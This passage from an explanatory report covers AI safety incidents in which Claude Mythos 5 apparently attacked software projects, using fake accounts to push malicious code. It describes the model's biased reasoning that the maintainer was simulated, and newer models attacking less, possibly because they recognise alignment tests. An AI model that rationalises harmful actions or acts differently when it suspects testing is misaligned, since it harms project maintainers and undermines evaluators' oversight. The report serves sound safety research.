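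They also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and counted how often models used them. Mythos 5 used them most. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude have such files too, so the likelihood ratio r in Bayes' rule is about 1 and the odds should not change. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is good evidence of bias, because ordinary carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

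### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic's September assessment suggests that better training tasks made Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less prone to biased reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues, but they offer a less comforting explanation. The model's reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test, and models that notice this generally do not attack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

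Both could contribute. Researchers could try to separate them by suppressing the signs of test recognition in Opus 5.5's activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then counting the attacks again. UK AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its reruns because the model recognised simulations too often for it to trust the results.

Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings on them by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different document for METR and relied on that document alone. For now, both the July and September explanations come from Anthropic, which made the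 models, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.
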